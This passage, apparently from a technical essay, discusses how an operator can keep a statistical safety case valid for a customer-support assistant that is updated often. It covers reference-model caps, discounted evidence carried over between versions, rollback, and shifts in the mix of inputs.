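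The record also has to describe the system that will become the new reference. If the candidate is already serving customers under a cap tied to the old reference, the cap may be blocking some of its harmful replies, and the released conversations would then understate how often it produces them. Reviewers would have to grade the blocked drafts too, or the operator would have to keep the cap and the old reference as part of the new reference.

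#### Using one version's record for the next

When the cap is tied to a fixed reference, one version's service record mostly does not count towards the next version's safety case. For example, if the cap allows up to five times the reference's rate of any behaviour, two successive versions can both meet it even though the first never leaks an address and the second leaks them at five times the reference's rate.

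A cap between successive versions does let evidence carry over, at a discount. If no output becomes more than 10% likelier per update, a harmless conversation with the previous version counts as $1/1.1$ of one with the new version, a conversation two versions back counts as $1/1.1^2$, and so on. A long history is worth at most ten full versions of data:

$$\frac{1}{1.1} + \frac{1}{1.1^2} + \frac{1}{1.1^3} + \dots = 10$$

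For the support assistant, that is about 690,000 conversations. If none was harmful, the 95% upper limit for the next version is about 4.3 harmful conversations per million, which is below what the operator allows even though the reference keeps moving. However, reviewers or a reliable judge would have to check every conversation, and the mix of inputs would have to stay the same.

The cap between versions is also awkward to enforce. Each version has to stay close to the previous system as deployed, with that system's own cap applied. To compute the previous system's probabilities, the operator may need to run its predecessor too, and so on back to the first version. If the operator compares only the two sets of weights, the bound can fail to carry over from one version to the next, because the older weights may produce replies that the older system would have blocked.

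A simpler option is to keep using the fixed reference for a random tenth of conversations. It would handle a million a month, so its record would reach 1.5 million conversations in about six weeks. Some customers would get an older assistant, but the operator would keep adding to the record of the model that the safety argument depends on.

### Rolling back

If an update goes wrong, the operator can return to an earlier version. The weights are then the same ones that were already tested, so the old evidence about the model applies. This works only if the operator has kept the old version ready to run, along with compatible tools and prompts.

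Fast release schedules make it harder to know how far to roll back. If customers take three days to report a fault, about 14 more versions will have shipped, and all of them may have inherited it, in which case returning to the previous version would not help. The assessed reference is the safest version to restore, but restoring it will not help if it already had the fault. The operator also has to remove the faulty versions' conversations from the training data, or the next model would learn the same behaviour from them.

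The reference can stop counting as safe, for example when somebody finds a harm that the assessors missed. Every version that relied on it then loses that support at once. The EU Code allows six months to find another safe reference, and a developer releasing a version every five hours would release more than 800 in that time.

### When the harm rate moves and the model does not

Even if the model is never updated, a measured risk goes out of date as the inputs change. Suppose no kind of input becomes more than 20% more common from one month to the next. Over a year, some could still become nearly nine times as common ($1.2^{12}$). In the worst case, a reference risk of 2 per million would rise to about 18 per million, well over the operator's limit.

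Methods that share out the chance of error do not solve this. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods for medical software work only if the data distribution stays the same. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after it reaches the market, the FDA's database of adverse events also cannot capture gradual deterioration, because it is not a reportable event.

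Updates can also change the inputs. If a new version gives better repair advice, customers may start asking it about more dangerous repairs. A divergence measured on last month's questions would not cover these, and nobody would have measured how often the reference causes harm when answering them. Keeping the reference in service for a tenth of conversations would help here as well. If customers do not know which version they will get, both versions receive the same kinds of new questions, and reviewers can see how often the reference now causes harm.
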